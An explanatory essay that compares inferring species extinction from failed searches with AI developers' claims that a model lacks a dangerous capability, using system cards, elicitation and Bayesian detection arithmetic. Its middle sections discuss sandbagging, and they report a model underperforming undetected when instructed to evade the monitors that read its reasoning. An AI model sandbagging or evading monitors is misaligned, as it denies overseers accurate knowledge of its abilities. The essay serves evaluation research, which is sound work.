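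Oxford Mathematics reports that large mammals people had searched for three to six times were likely to be found within 50 years of the last sighting, if they were still alive. A rodent-sized mammal could be missing for over a century and still be found. Extra searches made much more difference for large mammals than for small ones, so twenty failed searches for a rat are weaker evidence of extinction than twenty for a thylacine.

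The model gave the Saudi gazelle a 95% chance of being extinct after 79 years without a record. It gave the Chinese river dolphin a 72% chance after only nine years, because people had searched for it so much. It also predicted that both would reach 100% in the 2030s. The 100% is not literal, because a statistical model cannot rule out that one animal has survived.

### What each mistake costs

Conservationists can use rediscovery rates to estimate how often a listing would be wrong, but to choose a presumption they also need to know how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Inferring extinctions III*, the paper behind IUCN's thresholds, sets out the harms and benefits of right and wrong listings. These fit in a small table.

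| | The species is alive | The species is extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as extinct | Protection stops too early and the species may die out; scientists lose credibility if someone finds it | Extinction rates are right, money goes where it can help, and people recognise the loss |
| Listed as living | Extinction rates are right and the species can get protection | Money goes to a species that no longer exists, and extinction rates come out too low |

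A correct listing also helps researchers who study why species die out, because they need to know which ones did.

Let A be the harm from declaring a living species extinct, B the harm from listing an extinct species as living, and P the probability that the species is extinct. Declaring it extinct has an expected harm of (1 − P) × A, and listing it as living has an expected harm of P × B. Declaring it extinct has the lower expected harm when P is greater than A / (A + B). If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 0.5. IUCN's threshold of 0.9 makes sense if declaring a living species extinct is nine times as bad as listing an extinct one as living.

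Even if all 120 of Fisher and Blomberg's still-missing species are extinct, the probability that a missing mammal is extinct, if we know nothing else about it, is only 120/187, or 0.64. At that probability, someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should presume that it is extinct, while someone who thinks false absence is nine times as bad should presume that it is alive. They can agree on every number in the rediscovery studies and still disagree about the presumption, so more fieldwork alone would not settle Diamond's question.

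The ratio also varies between species. A mistaken declaration does little harm to a species that would die out anyway, and many rediscovered species are at high risk of extinction. Scheffers and colleagues found that 86% of the rediscovered birds and mammals and 92% of the amphibians were threatened, excluding species with too little data to classify. Some had probably disappeared again.

Other species recovered. Hunters seemed to have killed off the Guadalupe fur seal by 1892, but a small colony survived, and by the time of Australian Geographic's report the main population had grown to between 12,000 and 15,000. For a species like that, A is very large.

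### What the presumption rests on

The presumption of survival therefore depends on several facts about missing species, and anyone applying it elsewhere has to check whether similar facts hold there.

The presumption of survival needs a past record, and a doubtful record weakens it. Sharpe's rail, for instance, is known from one specimen from 1893 whose origin is uncertain, and Butchart and colleagues could infer nothing about whether the bird survives.

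The argument for presuming survival also requires that wrongly declaring a species extinct does more harm than wrongly presuming it survives. An assessor who wrongly keeps a species on the list can correct the mistake at the next review, but nobody can bring back a bird that died out after its protection ended. If both mistakes were equally easy to undo, there would be much less reason to presume survival.

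Continued protection has to be affordable. Often it costs little, because the missing species shares its forest with others that need the same protection, but it can be expensive. Scheffers and colleagues warn that the public may turn against conservation when land stays closed for a species that has gone, particularly if local people could use the land to make a better living. The cost also grows with time, because a presumption with no end date means someone must keep paying until the species is found.

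Finally, missing species have to be rediscovered often enough to make waiting worthwhile. About a third have been, but that average includes both forest mammals that moved into plantations and the thylacine. Presuming survival is much easier to defend for a small animal that lost its habitat and that few people have looked for than for a large, hunted one that more than 20 surveys have failed to find.

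## How AI developers conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability

In September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The safety report published with it, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), concludes that Astra had reached the highest level of danger OpenAI tracks in cyberattacks, because the model had produced attacks that worked. It also concludes that Astra had not reached that level in biology, because the model had scored too low on four tests. The biology conclusion resembles an extinction listing because both are judgments that something is absent.

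OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities against two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process with no human involved. After the four tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical".

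Developers infer that a model lacks a dangerous capability in four steps, according to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The developer defines a harm and a way to measure it, chooses a substitute task (a proxy task), elicits the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolates from the result to real use. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe nearly the same procedure and list the assumptions it needs. They say that the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind depend on it.

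All this is meant to find an upper limit on what the model can do. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as something that produces a number the model will not exceed in a particular use. A test score by itself gives only a lower limit, because it shows that the model can do at least that well. OpenAI acknowledges this in Astra's card, calling its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and adding that longer runs or further training could bring out more. To claim that a model lacks a capability, a developer has to turn the lower limit into an upper one, which requires an assumption at every step.

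### Defining the harm

A developer can test only for harms it has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart therefore ask whether the evaluators have considered every way the model could do damage. Evaluators may be able to do this for malicious users, because they only have to find the ways those users would find, and they can hire experts to help. Matching a government's weapons programme would be much harder. The assumption that evaluators have considered every way is even harder to defend for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might notice one that no human has.

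For biology, OpenAI looks for bottlenecks, the stages where a would-be attacker is most likely to get stuck. After a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, it listed five for the Critical level: creative ideas, novel design, help in the laboratory, help with operations, and laboratory automation. It based its conclusion about Astra on four tests, all of which concern novel design.

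Evidence that a model cannot design a new pathogen might be enough to place it below OpenAI's Critical threshold if the model had to do everything itself, because it could not make a new pathogen without designing it. But the threshold also covers helping an expert, and an expert who is already good at design may need help with something else. OpenAI says it is working with outside specialists to cover more routes.

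### Choosing a substitute task

Testers use harmless tasks that seem to need the same skills as building a weapon, because they cannot ask a model to build one and see whether it works. Astra had to predict how well altered versions of a virus shell used in gene therapy would package genetic material, and how mutations would change the activity of a human protein. It also had to predict which bat coronaviruses would enter cells through which mammals' receptors, and which mutations would arise as a virus and its bacterial host evolved together.

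| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of virus shells | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Activity of a mutated human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations in a virus that infects bacteria | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

Failure on a substitute task is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if every model with that capability could also do the task. For example, if every model able to help design a pathogen could also predict packaging well, then a model that predicts packaging badly cannot help design a pathogen. But if we know only that every model good at predicting packaging could help design a pathogen, a bad score proves nothing, because a model might be able to help without that skill. This is why Barnett and Thiergart accept a substitute task as a good measure only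 if a model that fails it is bound to fail at the real task too.

In ExploitBench, a set of cybersecurity tests built on known flaws in browser software, OpenAI gave Astra the description and the repair for one flaw, and the model failed to write a working attack on it. Astra then recalled a different flaw from its training and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI presents this as a warning that old flaws may inflate the scores, but it also shows that a model can fail at the assigned route and still do the harm. In a related test, ExploitGym, only attacks that use the intended flaw earn credit. That rule makes sense for comparing models' skill, but a run counted as a failure could contain a successful attack.

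The biology tests have a similar weakness. OpenAI tests packaging predictions because good ones "could reduce trial and error", but someone who cannot predict well could presumably run more trials. The skill saves time and money, which matters a great deal to an attacker, but that does not make it necessary.

OpenAI has a better argument for the protein test. The model receives about half of the measurements and must supply the rest. This is a narrower problem than inventing something new, so OpenAI thinks a low score may indicate limited ability at the harder problem. This reasoning suits a claim of absence because failing an easy test is stronger evidence of inability than failing a hard one. But models keep passing the easy tests. Astra passed three of the four tests for the High threshold, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of them because models may be close to the top of the scale.

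Even when a skill is necessary for a dangerous capability, it isn't obvious how low a model must score to rule that capability out. On packaging, Astra scored 0.528 and the threshold was 0.600. To conclude that Astra lacks the capability, OpenAI has to assume that 0.528 is too low to be dangerous, not just that some lower score would be. OpenAI says the thresholds for the three newer tests were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

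### Eliciting the best performance

Redwood Research distinguishes two risks that elicitation has to guard against. A human attacker might get better results from the model than the testers did. The model might also perform better in real use than in the test for reasons internal to the model.

To judge whether attackers could get a dangerous capability out of a model when testers could not, developers mostly compare the two groups' labour and skill. Redwood Research imagines a hundred full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled, so the terrorists probably can't get anything out of the model that the contractors can't. Developers can also give testers advantages that attackers lack. Barnett and Thiergart suggest letting testers use versions without safety training, and train those versions further,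 while the public gets only monitored access.

OpenAI reports results for the Critical biology tests from a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which was trained to comply with requests that the public version refuses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside testers using a similar version of a later model, with its biological safeguards removed.

For the High tests, OpenAI made a simpler correction and counted every refusal as a correct answer. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert threshold of 80%. With refusals counted as correct, it scored 90%. Without this correction, OpenAI could have mistaken refusals for a lack of knowledge. The corrected score may overstate what Astra knows, because it might have got some of the refused questions wrong, but this is acceptable for an upper limit.

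Testing a helpful-only version does not remove every reason a model might score below its ability. Redwood Research lists three: the model might dislike harmful tasks, imitate what a human would do, or be sandbagging. Including some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training will probably remove a general dislike of them. Sandbagging is harder to remove, because a model could do it only on the few tests that matter most and behave normally elsewhere.

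The next remedy is to train the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. Redwood Research gives an example with ten tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. Colluding with other AI systems is one of the test tasks, and the model does it badly. Training on the first five tasks will probably stop the model from holding back if it is doing so on all ten, but won't address the problem if it is holding back only on collusion.

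Training can also fail for more ordinary reasons. A model trained on human demonstrations may do worse than it would using its own methods. In one set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, and a model trained to work like the experts would lose that advantage. If the developer rewards good results instead, training can strengthen only the strategies that the model tries.

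A developer could instead argue that sandbagging is unlikely. A Redwood Research essay suggests three kinds of evidence: the model cannot think of sandbagging, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does worse on hard questions than on easy ones, as an honest test-taker would. Redwood judged the models of the time to be barely on the edge of being able to reason well enough to sandbag. Astra is well past that point. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it could underperform on tests without being detected. Astra did this under instruction, so the result does not show that it sandbagged in the biology tests.

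The other two kinds of evidence are still available, though they can be hard to interpret. On a test that OpenAI was about to retire, models had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Only one did in each case. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%, while Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%. Picking one protein at random each time would score about 20%. The models were not told that only one would bind, so the zeros may only mean that they tended to choose too many or too few. But a check on trends should still flag a stronger model whose score suddenly drops to zero.

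Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can currently justify assuming that tests have fully elicited the capabilities of a model acting on its own. In that case, testers have no human attacker to compare with and must get close to the model's true limit without knowing where it is.

### Extrapolating to real use

The last step assumes that real use will resemble the test. Redwood Research limits its argument to settings that stay fixed, because better training methods or better tools can make the same model more dangerous after its release. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond if the results change. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't take it back, and it probably can't assemble a test team that will think of everything the world's researchers will.

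A test's result also depends on how long the model runs. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents. The first working attack came after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded none. That attack was against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and adapting it to the official release took another 12 hours.

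Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra. It saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. Irregular used different targets and tested without internet access, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a developer with only Irregular's results could have written a fairly convincing report that Astra fell short of Critical.

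Developers also extrapolate to models they have not built yet. They look for precursors, simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop or add protections when a precursor shows up. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this also assumes that the dangerous ability cannot arrive without the precursor, and that the gap between them is long enough for someone to notice the precursor. They think neither assumption can be rigorously justified at present, because nobody has good methods for predicting the order in which abilities appear.

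### The inability argument and its confidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest kind, an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is safe because it could not cause the harm even if someone tried to make it do so. The developer then does not need to show that the model refuses bad requests, that monitors catch attackers or that the model has good intentions. OpenAI could no longer make this argument about Astra and cyberattacks, so it had to defend its safeguards instead.

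It is hard to say how confident anyone should be in such an argument. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that it has thought of every route, 90% sure that its substitute tasks are necessary for the harm, and 90% sure that it elicited nearly everything the model can do. If these assumptions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The chance could be as high as 90% if they tend to fail together, and it can't be lower than 70%. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, with independent assumptions, the developer would have to be about 96.5% sure of each one. These figures don't include the uncertainty in extrapolating to real use.

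The 73% is a lower bound on the probability that the capability is absent. If an assumption fails, the developer loses its reason for saying the model lacks the capability, but the model may still lack it.

A worse problem is that nobody knows how to arrive at the 90% figure. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Researchers can measure parts of it, for instance by training a model to hide an ability and checking whether testers recover it. But Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators have no track record of accurate forecasts about future models, and there may be few generations of models in which to build one.

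IUCN's assessors also have difficulty estimating how likely a trap is to detect a shrew, but they have to enter a number that a critic can change. In the biology section of Astra's card, OpenAI gives scores, thresholds, reasons and a conclusion, but no probability.

### Precautionary classification since 2025

Developers have partly avoided the problem by applying safeguards before they are sure that a model needs them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran tests that included trials on acquiring biological weapons, long virology tasks and attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them in place.

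OpenAI did much the same that year with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach" and would treat the model as High. It used the same wording for GPT-5.

By 2026, precaution applied to cyberattacks as well as biology, and to the Critical capability level as well as High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that after a few days of tests on Astra, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted it more strongly, monitored its reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra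 that did not meet the new rules. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release in the meantime.

In this case the doubt lasted 25 days and ended with a finding that the capability was present. This is a single case, and OpenAI had chosen it because the early results were strong, so we can infer little from it about how often such doubts turn out to be right. But it shows that precaution can be expensive, since holding up a company's most important product costs far more than keeping a missing bird on a list.

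In biology, by contrast, Astra passed three of the four High tests, and OpenAI still concluded only that models like it should be "precautionarily treated as High". In 2025 OpenAI took this precaution because it lacked definitive evidence. By September 2026 Astra had beaten the expert thresholds on most of the written tests, and the remaining doubt was whether such tests show that it would help a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI adds that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". This is closer to the IUCN's Possibly Extinct tag than the 2025 cases were, except that OpenAI leans towards thinking the capability is present while it waits for evidence that might reverse that view.

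Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it introduced protective measures for both. So a developer can take precautions against a capability even after concluding that a model falls below the threshold for it.

### What the wording commits a developer to

The phrases that developers use for these decisions sound alike, but they put the burden of proof in different places.

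| Model and capability | The developer's conclusion | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons help at ASL-3 | Unable to rule it out | Applied the ASL-3 safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | No "definitive evidence" | Applied the High safeguards |
| Astra in August 2026, Critical in cyberattacks | "cannot rule out" | Tightened security and paused some work |
| GPT-5.6, Critical in cyberattacks | "do not reach" | Kept safeguards at the High level |
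| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in biology | "does not need to be treated as Critical" | Kept safeguards at the High level |
| Claude Opus 5, automated AI research | "does not cross" | Treated the model as below the threshold |

A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a capability acts as if the model has it until there is evidence of absence, as the IUCN does with a missing species. When a developer says a model "does not reach" a capability level, a reader could easily think someone has shown the capability to be absent, though the evidence may be only a failed search. For example, OpenAI decided that GPT-5.6 was below Critical because, in testing, the models "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks" on hardened targets. No developer in the table concludes that it has ruled out a capability.

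"Does not need to be treated as" falls between the two. It concerns what OpenAI should do, not what Astra can do, so it could be correct even if the model had a little of the capability. It is probably the most accurate of the phrases, since the tests can support a decision about safeguards.

A single company can also use several phrases for one finding. In the summary of its card's preparedness section, OpenAI writes that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology. In the detailed section, it writes that it is "treating" Astra as High, and a few paragraphs later that it is doing so as a precaution. A reader who stopped at the summary would think OpenAI had established that Astra has the capability.

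OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the new models "meet" the High threshold in biology, and notes that their scores on the High-level tests had fallen slightly. The firmer word "meet" may again be a result of summarising. OpenAI also found in the card that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not reached eleven weeks earlier. These are different models, so the earlier finding may well have been right, but a finding that a capability is absent soon goes out of date when a developer releases models at this rate.

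Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 5 depends less on the model failing a particular test. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the model's research abilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5 and that it was "not close to substituting for" the company's own researchers and engineers. If a model is far below a threshold, the conclusion that it hasn't crossed it can hold even when testing missed a good deal of the model's ability. Astra's biology scores in the table suggest a similar margin for coronaviruses, but a thin one for virus shells.

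### Whether the reports support their conclusions

Barnett and Thiergart think most claims that a model lacks a capability go further than the evidence supports. They argue that a developer should not infer anything about a model beyond the specific tests unless it has justified its assumptions. They want regulators to require a public list of these assumptions and the reasons for them, have outside experts review it, and halt development if the reasons are inadequate. They would still run the tests, because a model's success on one is informative whatever the assumptions.

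Taken strictly, this would stop almost every developer, since Barnett and Thiergart also say that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions. Redwood Research is more lenient and accepts simplifying approximations for now, even from companies that want to keep risk low, provided that outsiders can see what the approximations are and why the company chose them. Under both positions, the developer has to write the assumptions down, but a reader of Astra's card has to reconstruct several of them.

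Reviewers have raised more specific doubts. MCNAIR, which assessed the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, points out that much of it depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The most recent automated test for that threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 appeared in September and describes the model as more capable in scientific reasoning. Relying on trials with human experts may be reasonable, since they are probably closer to real use than a quiz is, but outsiders cannot rerun them, so readers have to take more on trust.

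Mowshowitz worries that the GPT-6.2 models may have sandbagged in biology, partly because the new Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve the Critical label, "but I am not so confident that they don't". Outside readers can draw roughly the same conclusion from the published evidence, and it is much weaker than "below threshold".

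So far as OpenAI has replied, it has done so in its own documents. It admits that its tests give a lower bound, calls its Critical thresholds preliminary, and explains why it is replacing tests that had stopped being useful. Six days after publishing Astra's card, it added a caution to the section on the model's behaviour, saying that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution would apply to the biology section.

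OpenAI has also started to test for more of the bottlenecks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model carries out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. These tests come closer to creative ideas and laboratory automation than the earlier ones did. OpenAI calls them exploratory, so they probably don't influence the decision much yet.

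The best defence of the biology decision may be that OpenAI did not rely solely on the Critical capability being absent. Astra kept its High safeguards, so refusals, monitors and account bans would still be in place if the model were Critical after all. How much they would help depends on the attacker. OpenAI designed them on the theory that a novice needs repeated, tailored help over many steps and will probably run into one of them along the way, but an expert working on something new might need only a few good answers.

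## How much a failed search proves

A failed search is good evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found the thing had it been there. A glance around a kitchen is enough to rule out an elephant but not a mouse, which could be behind the fridge. The chance that a search would find something that is there is called the detection probability. We can use it to calculate how confident a run of failed searches should make us that a species is extinct or that a model lacks a capability, but most of the numbers in that calculation are guesses.

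### Adding up failed searches

Suppose 1,000 species are missing and half of them are still alive. Biologists search for all of them with a method that finds a living species half the time. They find 250, which leaves 750 missing. Of those, 500 are extinct, so a species still missing after the search has a 67% chance of being extinct. A second search finds another 125, which raises the chance to 80% for those still missing, and a third search raises it to 89%.

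This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that the species or capability is present. Let d be the detection probability of each search and n the number of searches that fail. If the thing is present, the chance that all n searches miss it is (1 − d)ⁿ, as long as the searches are independent. If it is absent, every search is bound to fail. The probability that it is present after n failures is therefore

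p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

Each search's contribution is easier to see in odds. A failed search with detection probability d multiplies the odds of absence by 1/(1 − d). If d is 50%, the odds double. If d is 99%, they rise a hundredfold, and it would take 44 failed searches with a detection probability of 10% to match that.

The formula also needs a starting probability, p, which the searches can't supply. Two people who agree about every search can still reach different results because they started with different values of p.

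### What sighting records can show

For many missing species, nobody has run a proper search, and biologists have only the dates of past sightings. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* (McCrea, Cheale and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for inferring extinction from these dates. Most of the methods build on two papers that the statistician Andrew Solow published in 1993.

Solow's simplest method assumes that people see a living species at a steady rate. Suppose an invented species has an 80-year record with six sightings, the last in year 40. If the species were alive for all 80 years, each sighting would be equally likely to fall in either half of the record. The chance that all six would fall in the first half is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, so the 40 years without a sighting look like strong evidence of extinction.

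The 1.6% is the chance of not seeing the species lately if it is alive, not the chance that it is alive. Alroy (2014) makes this point about such methods in *A simple Bayesian method of inferring extinction*, adding that any reasonable person wants the chance that the species is extinct given that nobody has seen it. Solow also derived a Bayesian version. If we start from even odds and treat every possible extinction date as equally likely, it gives the invented species a 14% chance of being alive, about nine times 1.6%.

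A more basic weakness of sighting records is that the number of sightings depends on how many people are looking as well as on how many animals there are. If the only naturalist in the area retired in year 40, the record would look the same as if the species had died out. Later methods allow for changes in search effort or for a population that declines before it disappears, but the answer can then depend on which method the researcher picks. McCrea and colleagues describe two plausible models that treat uncertain sightings differently and lead to different conclusions about the ivory-billed woodpecker.

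### The Records and Surveys Model

IUCN's Records and Surveys Model, which a team led by Colin Thompson published in 2017, uses searches as well as sightings. IUCN lets assessors enter one survey for each year without a record, and if several teams searched in the same year, assessors combine their work into one entry. They then estimate three numbers:

- the share of the species' likely habitat that the survey covered
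- the chance that the surveyors would have recorded the species, or recent evidence of it, in the area they covered if it was there
- the chance that they could have identified it reliably once they had recorded it

Multiplying the three numbers gives the detection probability. The last number matters most for species that are easily mistaken for others, because a surveyor may hear a rare warbler clearly and record it as a common one.

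Suppose a survey covers 0.6 of the habitat, has a 0.7 chance of recording the species there and a 0.9 chance of identifying it. The detection probability is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.378. One failed survey then raises the probability of extinction, P(E), from an assumed 0.50 to 0.62. After four failed surveys it is about 0.87, and after five it is about 0.91, which is above IUCN's threshold of 0.9 for Extinct. The P(E) from the Threats Model would also have to pass that threshold.

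These figures come from Bayes' rule, which the 2017 model does not use. In *Bayesian updating to estimate extinction from sequential observation data*, Thompson, Kodikara and colleagues describe the earlier model as linear, with no prior probabilities, and offer a Bayesian version that takes the same three inputs. The two versions can give different numbers for the same surveys, but Thompson and colleagues report that both led to the same conclusion about the Alaotra grebe, the Madagascan bird that lived around one lake.

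The grebe is a good case for the method because the surveys were likely to find any surviving birds. Thompson and colleagues put the detection probability of a dedicated survey at about 0.65. They started from even odds that the grebe was extinct in 1990, and after failed surveys that year and in 1993 and 1994, the probability of extinction was 96%. It would be 89% with the lowest plausible value for every input and 99% with the highest.

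In a year without a dedicated survey, the estimated probability that passing birdwatchers or biologists would notice a grebe, if any remained, was about 0.005. About 220 such years without a sighting would be as strong evidence of extinction as one dedicated survey that found no grebes. A long absence is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems when few people visit the place, though it would be stronger for a showy bird in a popular marsh.

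The starting probability affected the result more than the uncertainty about the surveys did. When Thompson and colleagues ran the calculation from 1970, they found that the grebe was almost certainly alive in 1988, the year of the last sighting they used. They then restarted the calculation in 1990 with even odds that it was alive. If they had started that year with a 95% chance instead, the same three surveys would have left the probability of extinction at only 55%. Even odds may still be reasonable, since nets and introduced fish were killing the birds and the formula has no term for a species that dies out between surveys, but choosing them required a judgement about threats that the surveys could not have supplied.

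In the invented example, an assessor who starts with a probability of extinction, P(E), of 0.2 needs eight failed surveys to raise it above 0.9, while one who starts at 0.8 needs only two. Small errors in the inputs also add up. If each of the three numbers that determine the detection probability is 0.1 too high, the true detection probability is 0.24, and five failed surveys give a P(E) of 0.80 instead of 0.91.

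### The same three numbers for an AI model

The three inputs have fairly natural counterparts in AI testing. The share of habitat searched becomes the share of relevant test conditions that the testers tried. The chance of recording the species becomes the chance that a model with the capability would show it under those conditions. The chance of identifying the species becomes the chance that the graders would recognise a success.

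A low value for any of these three numbers can ruin a test. A one-day limit would have hidden Astra's browser attack, and ExploitGym's scoring rule can miss a success achieved through an unintended flaw. The detection probability is the product of the three numbers, so it can't be higher than the lowest of them. Testers who try 30% of the relevant conditions have a detection probability of at most 0.3, even with perfect graders and unlimited patience.

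Coverage seems the hardest of the three to estimate. Without a list of all the conditions under which a model might show a capability, a coverage of 0.6 would be a guess about what share of them the search had tested.

Testers can measure the other two numbers, at least roughly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a positive control, in which testers run their procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and report how often they draw it out. (Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do.) Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate, and that without it a failed test "cannot be weighed at all". But the measured rate will be too high for the new model if that model recognises that it is being tested and holds back, while the reference model does not.

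The formula so far assumes that a search never finds something that isn't there. That is nearly true of a careful bird survey, but AI tests can produce false alarms. A lenient grader can pass a useless protocol, and attackers can get something harmful out of almost any model if the definition of harm is loose enough. If f is the chance of such a false alarm, a failed search multiplies the odds of absence by (1 − f)/(1 − d). Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, one failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and even five failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. Readers therefore need both success rates to interpret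 a failed campaign, not just a developer's claim that its attacks usually work.

Searches are also easy to overcount. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, Kaur counts them as one search, because a wrong idea at the start can spoil all hundred. A second search has to start without any information from the first.

### When every search misses the same thing

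The formula multiplies (1 − d) by itself n times, which is correct only if each search has an independent chance of success. In the worked example, each survey covered 60% of the habitat. If every team walked the same 60% and the last survivors stayed in the other 40%, no number of surveys would find them. The surveys of the Hawaiian oloma'o, which left out one plateau, had this problem to a lesser degree.

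A search has a blind spot if a species or capability could be present in a form that none of the methods used would detect. Let b be the chance that it is in the blind spot if it is present, and d the chance that a single search detects it if it is present outside the blind spot. The chance that n searches all miss something that is present is then b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the total approaches b.

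The table gives the probability of extinction after different numbers of failed surveys, starting from even odds. The first column of results repeats the worked example. In the next, every survey covers the same 60% of the habitat and the survivors don't move. In the last, all the surveys share a blind spot of 0.2, and the detection probability outside it stays at 0.378.

| Failed surveys | Independent surveys | Same 60% every time | Shared blind spot of 0.2 |
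|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

After the first few surveys, the size of the blind spot matters more than the number of searches. Starting from even odds, with a blind spot of 0.2, the probability of absence can never pass 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.83, so the species would stay Possibly Extinct however many searches fail. The probability can reach 0.9 only if the blind spot is smaller than about 0.11, and 0.99 only if it is smaller than about 0.01.

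The Aldabra banded snail, from the Seychelles, may be an example. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* reports that nobody recorded a living snail or a fresh shell after 1997. Systematic surveys for the species found none in 2005 and 2006, and a biologist announced in 2007 that it was extinct. It was rediscovered in 2014. If each survey independently had an 80% chance of finding the snail, both would have missed it only 4% of the time. The surveyors could have been that unlucky, but it is at least as plausible that the detection probability was lower than anyone thought or that both surveys missed the snail for the same reason.

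In AI testing, sandbagging could create a blind spot shared by a very large number of tests. If a model underperforms whenever it recognises a test, a thousand tests that it recognises are not much better than one. Kaur uses information theory to argue similarly that when all the results pass through a single decision by the model about how to behave under test, together they can reveal no more about its abilities than that decision does. Tests can also share a blind spot without sandbagging, because testers who share a mistaken idea about how to prompt a model will all fail to find the capability.

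Testers can reduce a blind spot by adding a method with different weaknesses. If the new method covers half of the 0.2 blind spot, the limit rises from 0.83 to 0.91. Repeating the old methods could not raise it, however many times they were used. For the same reason, a survey team might bring a detector dog instead of more traps, and AI testers might train a model further instead of writing more prompts.

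An assessor can't measure a blind spot with the methods that have it, so the best available evidence is indirect, such as how often a new method has found things that older methods missed. Leaving the blind spot out of the calculation is the same as setting it to zero.

### Three thousand failures in a row

Because a model is software, evaluators can easily repeat one test thousands of times, which bird surveyors cannot do. The arithmetic is similar to that for failed searches, but it only estimates how often the model succeeds when tested with that one method.

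If a model succeeds at rate r, the chance that it fails n independent trials in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. So if a model fails about 3,000 trials in a row, testers can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1 in 1,000. Kaur gives the number of trials needed for several rates.

| Success rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no success |
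|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

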